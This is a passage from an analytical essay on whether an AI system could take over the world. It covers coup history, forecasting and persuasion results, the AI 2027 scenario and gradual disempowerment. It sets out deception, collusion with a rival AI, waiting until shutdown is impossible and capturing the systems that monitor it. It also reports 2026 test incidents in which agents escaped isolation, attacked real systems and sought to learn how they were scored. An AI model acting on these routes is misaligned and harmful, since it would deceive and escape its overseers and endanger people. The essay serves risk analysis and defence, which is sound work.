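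Cortés did not keep what he had won either. According to World History Encyclopedia, the Spanish crown reduced his powers, and by the mid-sixteenth century settlers and a regular colonial government had replaced the conquistadors. Spain already had the officials, ships and laws to govern the territory. An AI that took over a country would have no such state behind it unless it had already captured one.

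The world is also a much harder target than a state. Luttwak argued that a coup needs a political centre to seize, and the world does not have one. It has nearly 200 governments, some with nuclear weapons, and one government's soldiers do not take orders from another. Plotters who seize key points in their own country still do not control its neighbours. In Benin in December 2025, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and other West African states sent troops. Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup* reports that undecided soldiers concluded the government would win, and the coup collapsed.

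Outside powers don't always step in. When soldiers overthrew Niger's president in 2023, neighbouring governments imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but the new rulers stayed in power. Someone who took over one large state could also use its army and money against the next, as Cortés used his allies against neighbouring peoples after Tenochtitlan fell.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, another participant asked why there has never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that larger empires are harder to hold together, because messages have to travel further and between more languages, and because people lose their sense of belonging to one group when their enemies become weak and distant. Distance and language would be minor problems for an AI that could run copies of itself in many countries. It is less clear whether the copies would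 stay loyal to one another. Even if they did, foreign governments would remain an obstacle, and if the first takeover were visible, those governments would have more time to prepare than Moctezuma did.

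## Long-range strategy against humans who have AI tools

Governments trying to stop an AI takeover would have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue from this that an AI's greater intelligence would give it little advantage in a long struggle against people who use AI tools. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI with long-term goals.

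### Two firms

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, and might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

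A sophisticated forecast can be much more accurate than a rule of thumb, but only within the prediction horizon. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI's advantage over people will be largest in short-term work and small in long-term strategy. People can use AI for the short-term work, so an AI with long-term goals would have to beat humanity equipped with all its AI tools.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better strategy. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can check whether the share goes up. To add much more than that, an AI chief executive would need plans that nobody could check along the way, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen for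 reasons that may be clear only after working through a vast number of possible moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games, and they think the real world is too unpredictable for them.

Chess is an awkward example for them, though, because they mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that the human would now presumably be superfluous. A human chief executive could likewise become the slowest part of the first firm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept the point about chess but think speed rarely matters elsewhere. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

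### What Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's average scores on the army's cognitive entrance tests. The average for all men is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
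| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The average chief executive of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They doubt that firms are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much those firms pay their leaders.

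The figures suggest that, among people, a few more points on a test matter less for leadership than other qualities do. But they show who gets a job, not how much intelligence helps in doing it. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, while boards and voters also look for experience, contacts and charm. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions involve more people. The scale also stops at 9, two standard deviations above the average, so no occupation's average could have reached the top 0.1%.

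The scores are even weaker evidence about machines. Mayors and doctors differ by only 0.6 standard deviations. An AI might differ from both by working a hundred times faster or running thousands of copies of itself, and no army test measures how much either would help.

### A plan made of short steps

A long-term goal doesn't require a long-term plan. A company that wants to lead its market in ten years can cut costs and sign up customers this quarter, see what worked and then decide what to do next. Each of these steps has a result that can be checked, which makes it the kind of task at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. Money, allies and access to computers are useful in most possible futures, so someone can collect them without knowing which future is coming.

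Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, worked out what long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. In each period, their decision-maker chooses a number X, which could be a factory's output. The best value of X, called θ, changes over time. The loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first part is the penalty for being in the wrong place, and the second is the penalty for moving, which α scales. Because the penalty for moving is squared, one big move adds a larger penalty than several small ones covering the same distance, so early warning helps by letting the decision-maker move gradually. At the end of each period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts of θ for every future period.

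The best policy sets X to a weighted average of its previous value and the expected values of θ. If α is 1 and each period counts 5% less than the one before, the weights are 39% on the previous X, 39% on θ in the current period, 14% on θ in the next period, and 8% on θ in all later periods combined.

Millner and Heyen then asked how the decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between near and distant periods. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when moves carried a large penalty, hardly any went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead. An event that is twenty periods away now will later be two periods away, and a good forecast then makes up for a bad one today. When Millner and Heyen left out this updating, distant forecasts often looked more valuable than near ones, because the distant future is more uncertain.

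The model has two limits that matter for a takeover. First, the decision-maker's actions do not affect θ, and Millner and Heyen say their conclusions apply less to large actors that change their own surroundings. An AI seeking power would provoke people to respond. Second, the model leaves out mistakes that the decision-maker cannot recover from. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), contrasts flexible planners with farmers, who cannot switch crops halfway through the season and so need a reliable forecast before they sow. The model therefore fits a slow accumulation of money and influence better than an attempt to seize power in a single move.

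If long-range forecasts are of little use, an AI gains little from making better ones, which supports Barak and Edelman's argument. But the AI also doesn't need them to win, which weakens the argument. The advantage then goes to whoever predicts the next few steps better and adjusts with less effort. People with good AI advisers can match the AI's predictions, but they fall behind if waiting for a human decision slows them down too much or if they can't trust the advisers.

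### How small advantages add up

Barak and Edelman say that an AI chief executive's advantage would be "much more muted, if any". Even a muted advantage can be enough to win a majority of many contests. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, such as sales contracts or local elections. It can expect to win 55.55 of them, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A majority is 51, about one standard deviation below the expected number, so that side wins a majority about 84% of the time.

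The table shows how the result depends on the kind of contest. The side's average chance of winning a single attempt is 55% in every row.

| What the side has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Win one decisive contest | 55% |
| Win most of 11 independent contests | 63% |
| Win most of 101 independent contests | 84% |
| Win most of 1,001 independent contests | 99.9% |
| Win most of 101 contests when its errors are correlated | 58% |
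| Win all of five contests, with one attempt at each | 5% |
| Win all of five contests, with up to three attempts at each | 62% |

For the row with correlated errors, suppose the side's methods suit the circumstances half the time. It wins 65% of its contests when they do and 45% when they don't. It still wins 55% on average, but when its methods are wrong, they are wrong in all its contests at once. This is a weakness for an AI that works through many copies of itself, because the copies share the same blind spots.

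An AI with a slight advantage would therefore do best in a long series of small contests in which each loss does little harm. A plan with five essential steps and no second chances would nearly always fail, even if the AI were favoured at every step. Its opponents would prefer a single decisive contest, or rules under which one detected attempt ends the project. They could also study their early losses and copy what worked, so the AI's 55% chance of winning each contest might not last for all 101.

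### Forecasting contests

Experiments can partly settle whether AI has even a slight advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple tools. They think forecasts of such events involve a lot of unavoidable error and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

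The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested this by comparing a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
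| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. According to Metaculus, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Anyone can enter that contest, so its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

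Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers in 2025 projected from the trend in AI scores that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

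That announcement is weaker evidence than the Metaculus results, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. The company also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for some questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 entrants, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price.

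Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since none of these results puts AI clearly ahead of the best human teams. But AI closed a large gap in about a year, and it is too early to tell whether it has reached a ceiling or will soon overtake them. Football offers some evidence of a ceiling. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 World Cup matches, and none was significantly better than another. Just before kick-off, the best model had an average error score of 0.497, almost the same as the betting market's 0.498. Giving equal odds to a win, a draw and a loss would score 0.667.

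Skill may help more in forecasting politics than in forecasting the weather. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Better judgement therefore let people forecast five times as far ahead with the same reliability, a much larger gain than better measurements bring to weather forecasts. Barak and Edelman are probably right that skill stops helping beyond some horizon, but for many political questions that horizon is further away than an average person's forecasts would suggest. Nobody knows whether AI can extend it, because the Metaculus contests cover only a few months and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over several years.

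Most forecasting contests are about what will happen, but a strategist also has to predict what would happen if they took a certain action. AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

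Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. People preparing to resist an AI system might also underestimate what it can do.

The largest difference between human and AI forecasters is now price. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Cheap forecasts are very useful to anyone who works in short steps and corrects course along the way. But defenders can buy them too, as one would expect from Barak and Edelman's argument.

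### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman were sceptical about AI manipulation more generally. They compared it to getting a bone away from a dog, where being much cleverer than the dog does not help much.

Later experiments show that AI is good at changing opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed British political issues with a language model for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their views 2.94 points (41%) further on a 100-point scale than a written message from the same model did, which implies that the conversation moved them about ten points in total. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the research involved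 76,977 people and 19 models, and that how developers trained and instructed a model after its initial training affected its persuasiveness far more than its size did.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than skilled people who had time to prepare and could win large cash prizes. Some of them had come through a three-week, four-round elimination tournament. The conversations had a median length of 14 minutes.

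Changing what people do is a harder test of persuasion than changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with an AI conversation about something neutral. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models also outperformed people at writing appeals for donations.

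These results make Barak and Edelman's general scepticism out of date, but they hardly test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. Signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice, and people often give to charity without an AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier experiment, in which an AI tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus. No experimenter could ethically test whether an AI can talk someone into ruining their own life.

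But someone seeking power may not need that kind of persuasion. The officers in Singh's study of coups joined the side they expected to win, and Tlaxcala's leaders had sound reasons to help Cortés. In both cases it was enough to change what people believed about their situation, because they then acted in their own interests. The experiments suggest that AI is good at changing beliefs, at least among strangers who have agreed to a short chat. A general who suspects an AI of plotting a coup would be much harder to convince, and could ask another AI to check its claims.

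### Running a shop

Trials of AI in business are closer to the two-firm thought experiment. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold goods below cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth $15. The shop lost money. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop lost money much less often, although staff could still talk the AI into bad deals.

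Andon Labs also ran a longer trial in which models managed a simulated vending machine. The best model started with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a human tester. But in some runs that model misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

The models in these trials are well over a year old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what current models would do. The trials also tested day-to-day management rather than strategy. The shop's customers could exploit it just by asking for a discount, and a rival firm would have tried much harder.

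### Reinforcement learning and short-term tools

The 2022 essay's view of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, has aged worse than the rest of the essay. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of the task, because a system that reaches a dead end never receives the reward.

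Their mathematics is right. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so it rarely has a success to learn from. At 99%, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. Language models learn so much from text before reinforcement learning begins that on many tasks they start close enough to success to improve quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that rewarding a language model for correct answers had raised its score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Leading developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train models for mathematics, programming and other work with many steps.

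Barak and Edelman also pointed out that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. Developers have partly got around this. A computer can mark a model's mathematical answer and let it try again, and forecasting companies have their systems use old news to predict events whose outcomes are already known. But old news can't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Learning long-term strategy by trial and error therefore remains as slow as Barak and Edelman said, unless simulations become good enough to replace real experience.

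The success of reinforcement learning also weakens Barak and Edelman's assumption that people will have powerful tools with only short-term goals. In their example, an AI that writes software and the tests for its own future work might plant a faulty test today to earn easy rewards later. They thought it would not, because its training rewards each task separately. This argument becomes less convincing as developers reward models for longer tasks, in which accepting an early loss can bring more reward later. Barak and Edelman suggest extracting short-term tools from long-term systems and having people check an AI's reasoning, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Both ideas may work, but people would have to put them into practice, and checking takes time.

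The central comparison, between a firm run by a human with AI advisers and a firm run by an AI, still stands. A hostile AI would face humans with AI tools, not the humans of 2022, and any forecasting or engineering skill that both sides can buy gives neither an advantage. The forecasting contests and business trials also don't show an AI making brilliant plans that take years to succeed. But the comparison assumes that the human chief executive is really in charge. If the AI advisers are right often enough, and checking them is slow enough, the chief executive may start approving whatever they recommend. The two firms would then be run in much the same way, even though no AI had planned it.

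## AI takeover scenarios, step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known takeover scenario, describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems earn the trust of their makers and then of the government. A chief executive who approves whatever AI advisers recommend is a small-scale example of the same thing. In the "race" ending, one of two, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

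Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of it guesswork. Its dates are still not obviously absurd. According to wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the group behind the scenario now expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI company sometime in 2027, if development continues on its present path.

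### The race ending

By October 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that does research better than the company's staff. Some researchers suspect it is deceiving them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, with the details "to be figured out along the way". So no human or AI in the story starts with a plan for the whole takeover.

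Agent-5 reads the company's internal messages and works out what evidence would alarm the committee and what would reassure it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, persuading the committee takes no great skill, because it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and a Chinese rival was only a few months behind. Within a few months, Agent-5 is advising most senior officials. It could plausibly attempt a coup then, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

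In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and human workers build the first factories under the AI's instructions. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

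In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the aims of the old ones. In 2030 the successor runs out of room for its factories and kills the people in the way.

In the scenario, the machines take over, in the sense of gaining dominance, well before the killing. People probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, and by late 2029 everyone knows that the machines could overpower them. Doubting that an AI could kill everyone is therefore not, by itself, a reason to doubt the takeover.

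The table breaks the story into four steps. The entries are judgements about what a real AI would need at each one.

| Step | What the AI must predict | How far ahead | Could feedback replace foresight? | Could it recover from an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining trust and access | What its overseers will find suspicious or reassuring | Days or weeks | Mostly. It sees how people react to each piece of advice. | From a clumsy remark, yes. From proof of deception, probably not. |
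| Gaining resources | What officials, investors and a rival AI will agree to | Weeks or months | Mostly. It can change an offer that people refuse. | Usually |
| Building industry | Shortages, breakdowns and when machines can manage without people | Months, or a few years for large projects | Yes, for most of the work | Yes, but it loses time |
| Removing human power | Whether anyone will be left who can strike back | The length of the attack, plus the preparations | Hardly | Probably not, unless it is already dominant |

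The middle two steps are much like running a business, and a partial model is enough for them. Building industry avoids part of the problem that Mises described. The AI plans production inside the zones, where it has removed most of what might disturb the plan. At first it buys from the human economy outside, so it can use market prices as a guide. Once it supplies itself, it no longer has those prices. It might then waste a great deal, as Soviet planners did, and still stay in power.

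Gaining trust is riskier for an AI than the race ending makes it look. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link through which Agent-4's copies share memories, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. If two of the six had voted the other way, the result would have been human extinction, and no amount of intelligence would guarantee a correct forecast of a vote that close.

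### Kaveh's objection

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how a hostile superintelligence could arise, then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans. In Kaveh's view, though, the scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough attacker can hack, or like a chessboard on which the stronger player always wins.

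Kaveh accuses these authors of assuming that a superintelligence could predict unpredictable events, duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Only the first objection is purely about prediction. The second is about physical limits, since moving millions of tonnes of steel would take a long time even in a perfectly predictable world. The third involves both, because the AI would have to guess who might notice something and hide physical things from them.

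The point about prediction applies mainly to the last step, since the AI in *AI 2027* gets through the earlier ones by waiting and adjusting. But Kaveh is right that people who fear AI often argue as if the world were a chessboard. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues somewhat like this in *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, which addresses the general question without naming Kaveh. He compares someone who demands to know the AI's exact method to someone who doubts that the CIA could kill them and plans to wear a bulletproof vest. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because the CIA has money, weapons and staff as well as clever people, and it still doesn't always succeed. A US Senate committee found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965, but he ruled Cuba for four more decades.

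The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the related point that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last and that at some point they will exceed people. He may well be right, but a more intelligent system still has to wait for its experiments to finish. *AI 2027* partly allows for this. In its scenario, some people are still better than Agent-5 at niche skills in mid-2028, because Agent-5 has only a few months' experience of most professions.

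### Materials and secrecy

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* raises the separate objection that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, and in most scenarios stops if someone interrupts them. An AI that understood this would see that destroying the industry that supports it would be self-defeating. That is a good reason for the AI not to attack early, but it no longer applies once machines can run the power stations and chip factories themselves.

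The supply chains in *AI 2027* take about two years to build, with official permission and a great deal of human labour, which is extremely fast. A million robots a month is not an absurd number in itself, since the world's carmakers build several times as many cars, but the car industry took decades to grow that large. In the scenario, the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with outside trade. If robot production doubles every year after the end of 2028, the factories make about 32 million more robots by the middle of 2030. If it doubles every six months, they make about 61 million, or one for every 135 people. That might be enough to guard the important sites, but it seems too few to cover prairies and ice caps with factories, as the AI is doing by then.

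Kaveh therefore has good reason to doubt the date, but slow construction delays a takeover without preventing it. An economy has to double ten times to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and thirty if it doubles every three years. The extra twenty years would help people only if they used that time to regain control.

Secrecy is less of a problem for the AI than Kaveh suggests, because most of the preparations in the race ending happen in public. Governments approve the zones, the robots and the weapons, so a shipload of steel wouldn't reveal the AI's plan. The AI has to hide its intentions and, at the end, the attack.

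Even intentions are hard to hide for long. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone finds convincing proof of the deception. Over the roughly 30 months between Agent-5's arrival and the attack, the chance of staying hidden is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Over the first six months, it is about 74%. The shorter period may be the one that matters, because Agent-5 gradually takes over the systems that monitor it, and exposure after 2029 would come too late. People who want to stop such an AI would do best to look for proof early and prevent it from controlling the monitoring.

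### What the scenario's authors reply

Alexander's main answer to doubts about how an AI could kill everyone is that the AI can wait. He is sceptical of faster methods, because an AI that killed everyone soon after its creation would lose its electricity, and the self-copying molecular machines that might replace human industry may be physically impossible. But if people, for their own reasons, put AI in charge of factories, armies and government offices, it would not need a brilliant plan. It would have the power of a dictator who controls the military and the economy, and such dictators have rarely had trouble killing people.

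This is a good reply to Kaveh's points about prediction and supply chains, because the AI gains control through years of ordinary delegation rather than exceptional foresight. The outcome also depends on choices that people have not yet made. Alexander mentions some of them, such as refusing to automate armies or playing different AIs off against each other, but doubts that they would hold for centuries. He argues that a single failure of the control scheme would be enough for the AI to win.

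Whether that is true depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The AI's overall chance is 10% if people shut it down after the first failure, but 88% if it gets twenty independent tries. The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman expects something close to the first case. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with Shapira, he argues that failures short of extinction would give people opportunities to learn and to stop the technology, if necessary with military strikes on the company responsible. Shapira replies that he doesn't see anyone who holds a button that would stop all the AI companies.

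Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different problem a year before Kaveh, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Yet the scenario also includes technology good enough to cure ageing by 2029, and a world with such technology should have much better defences too.

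Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that real events would probably be much messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple to save words. He could imagine a messy war instead of a clean surprise attack. He also agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack. But someone has to build the defences. If all the superintelligent AIs are hostile, they can work hard on the defences that don't threaten their plans and neglect the ones that do, and people might not be able to tell the difference.

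Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, answered in the same discussion that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences. If the AI missed a good idea on the list, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo also thought that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Here the slowness that Kaveh stresses helps the defenders, if they have a second AI they can trust.

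Rivalry among several hostile AIs might not protect people. Lukas Finnveden, a participant in the discussion, expected the AIs to join forces against humanity and divide the spoils, as they do in *AI 2027*. Another participant replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with people. Neither outcome is easy to predict, even for the AIs, since each has to bet that its partner will keep the bargain.

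### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they need human work. US households earn most of their money by working, and their spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms do well by making what people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can also vote, strike or boycott, which is effective partly because others need their cooperation.

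In this scenario, AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Firms that require human approval for their decisions fall behind firms that don't, and investors move their money to the firms that are ahead. As wages shrink, a smaller share of spending reflects what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process. Workers who expect machines to replace them stop learning the skills they would need to take the work back.

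Small differences are enough to drive this. Suppose that AI-run firms have 5% of a market and grow 10% a year faster than firms in which people check the decisions. The AI-run firms would have half the market after 31 years and 95% after 62. Slight overhunting could similarly wipe out a large animal species over thousands of years without any hunter knowing the total.

No participant has to forecast anything beyond its own next decision, and no AI has to want power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. This scenario fits the definition of a takeover only loosely, because people agree to most of the steps. But it could end with nobody able to overrule the machines, and the unpredictability of society would not have prevented it.

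Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for, from a worse one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run firms outbid them. In the milder outcome, economic growth and household incomes could look excellent throughout but would no longer measure what people cared about, as happened with the rising meat deliveries that Soviet planners tracked in Ryazan.

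*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This loss of power might stop partway if progress stalled, or if the disruption provoked a political backlash that slowed it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition and lobbying may weaken any backlash.

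Governments have also dealt with competitive pressure before. If safety checks put one airline at a disadvantage, a law requiring every airline to do them removes the disadvantage. A state that no longer depends on people's taxes may also still represent them. Norway's government receives large revenues from oil and gas, and Norway is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it still needs its people to work.

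*Gradual Disempowerment* is a long-range forecast about a society, so anyone who believes that nobody can predict complex systems should not be very confident that it is right or that it is wrong. They also can't dismiss it by pointing to the difficulty of planning a takeover, because nobody plans the takeover it describes.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests by developers or government testers. In the largest case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

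*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems. It concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it reports no attempt at concealment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes another case, in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

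Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the Hugging Face case that the agents acted of their own volition, although it agrees that software doesn't need a will to do terrible damage. Volition hardly matters to the question of control. The agents got past obstacles that their developers hadn't expected them to, and hundreds of them worked together without a human coordinator. That makes it a little harder to believe the ending of *AI 2027* in which people defeat Agent-4 by cutting off communication among its copies.

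The incidents are weak evidence about larger attempts to take control. The agents had narrow goals and found out almost immediately whether an action had worked. None had to win over a general, keep a factory supplied or hold on to anything once its owners objected. Access to a company's computers also gives an agent much less than power over the company, let alone over a society.

The break-ins do offer some evidence of how people respond to warnings. People discovered them and investigated them in public, as Korman would hope. Both companies then released more capable models within months, so detection has not stopped development so far. A real attempt to seize power would presumably provoke a stronger reaction. The investigators could also examine only the incidents that somebody had noticed.

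### Where unpredictability protects people

Humans are best protected when a takeover depends on a step that must stay secret beforehand and succeed on the first try. An early coup by Agent-5 would be such a step. Agent-5 could not rehearse the whole operation without revealing it, and it would have no data on how thousands of officers, engineers and rival governments would respond to something unprecedented. The plotters in Moscow and Ankara misjudged even their own countries. The AI might be defeated if one general refused to cooperate or somebody disconnected one data centre in time.

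Agent-5 waits because of this uncertainty. By 2030 its successor controls the armies and the factories, so almost any resistance would fail, and it no longer needs to predict accurately how people will resist. In the story, unpredictability gives people about two more years, during which they hand over more power.

Waiting would be more dangerous for a real AI if people kept several independent sources of power, such as armies that use systems from different developers, power stations that people can run by hand, and a rival AI that people have good reason to trust. A hostile AI would have to anticipate each of these, and its first serious mistake would be more likely to end its takeover attempt.

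### What defenders cannot predict

Defenders also have trouble forecasting. In *AI 2027*, people can't identify the last month in which they could have kept control until it has passed. Each decision to give Agent-5 more authority seems reasonable at the time, and none is obviously the irreversible one. Earlier warnings about AI disasters have not come true, so people discount the later ones.

Tests for deception have a similar weakness. Suppose one in 20 AI systems is deceptive, and a test flags 90% of the deceptive systems and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 45 deceptive and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. A company under pressure to release its product will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm as false too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain ignores its lie detectors for this reason. The tests may also become less informative as models learn to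 recognise them. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks current risk assessment and governance methods would probably not detect a loss of control until it was too late, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If AI research speeds up as much as he fears, the defenders' feedback loop could be too slow even if every part of it worked, like that of a central bank whose interest rate changes take effect only after inflation has already changed.

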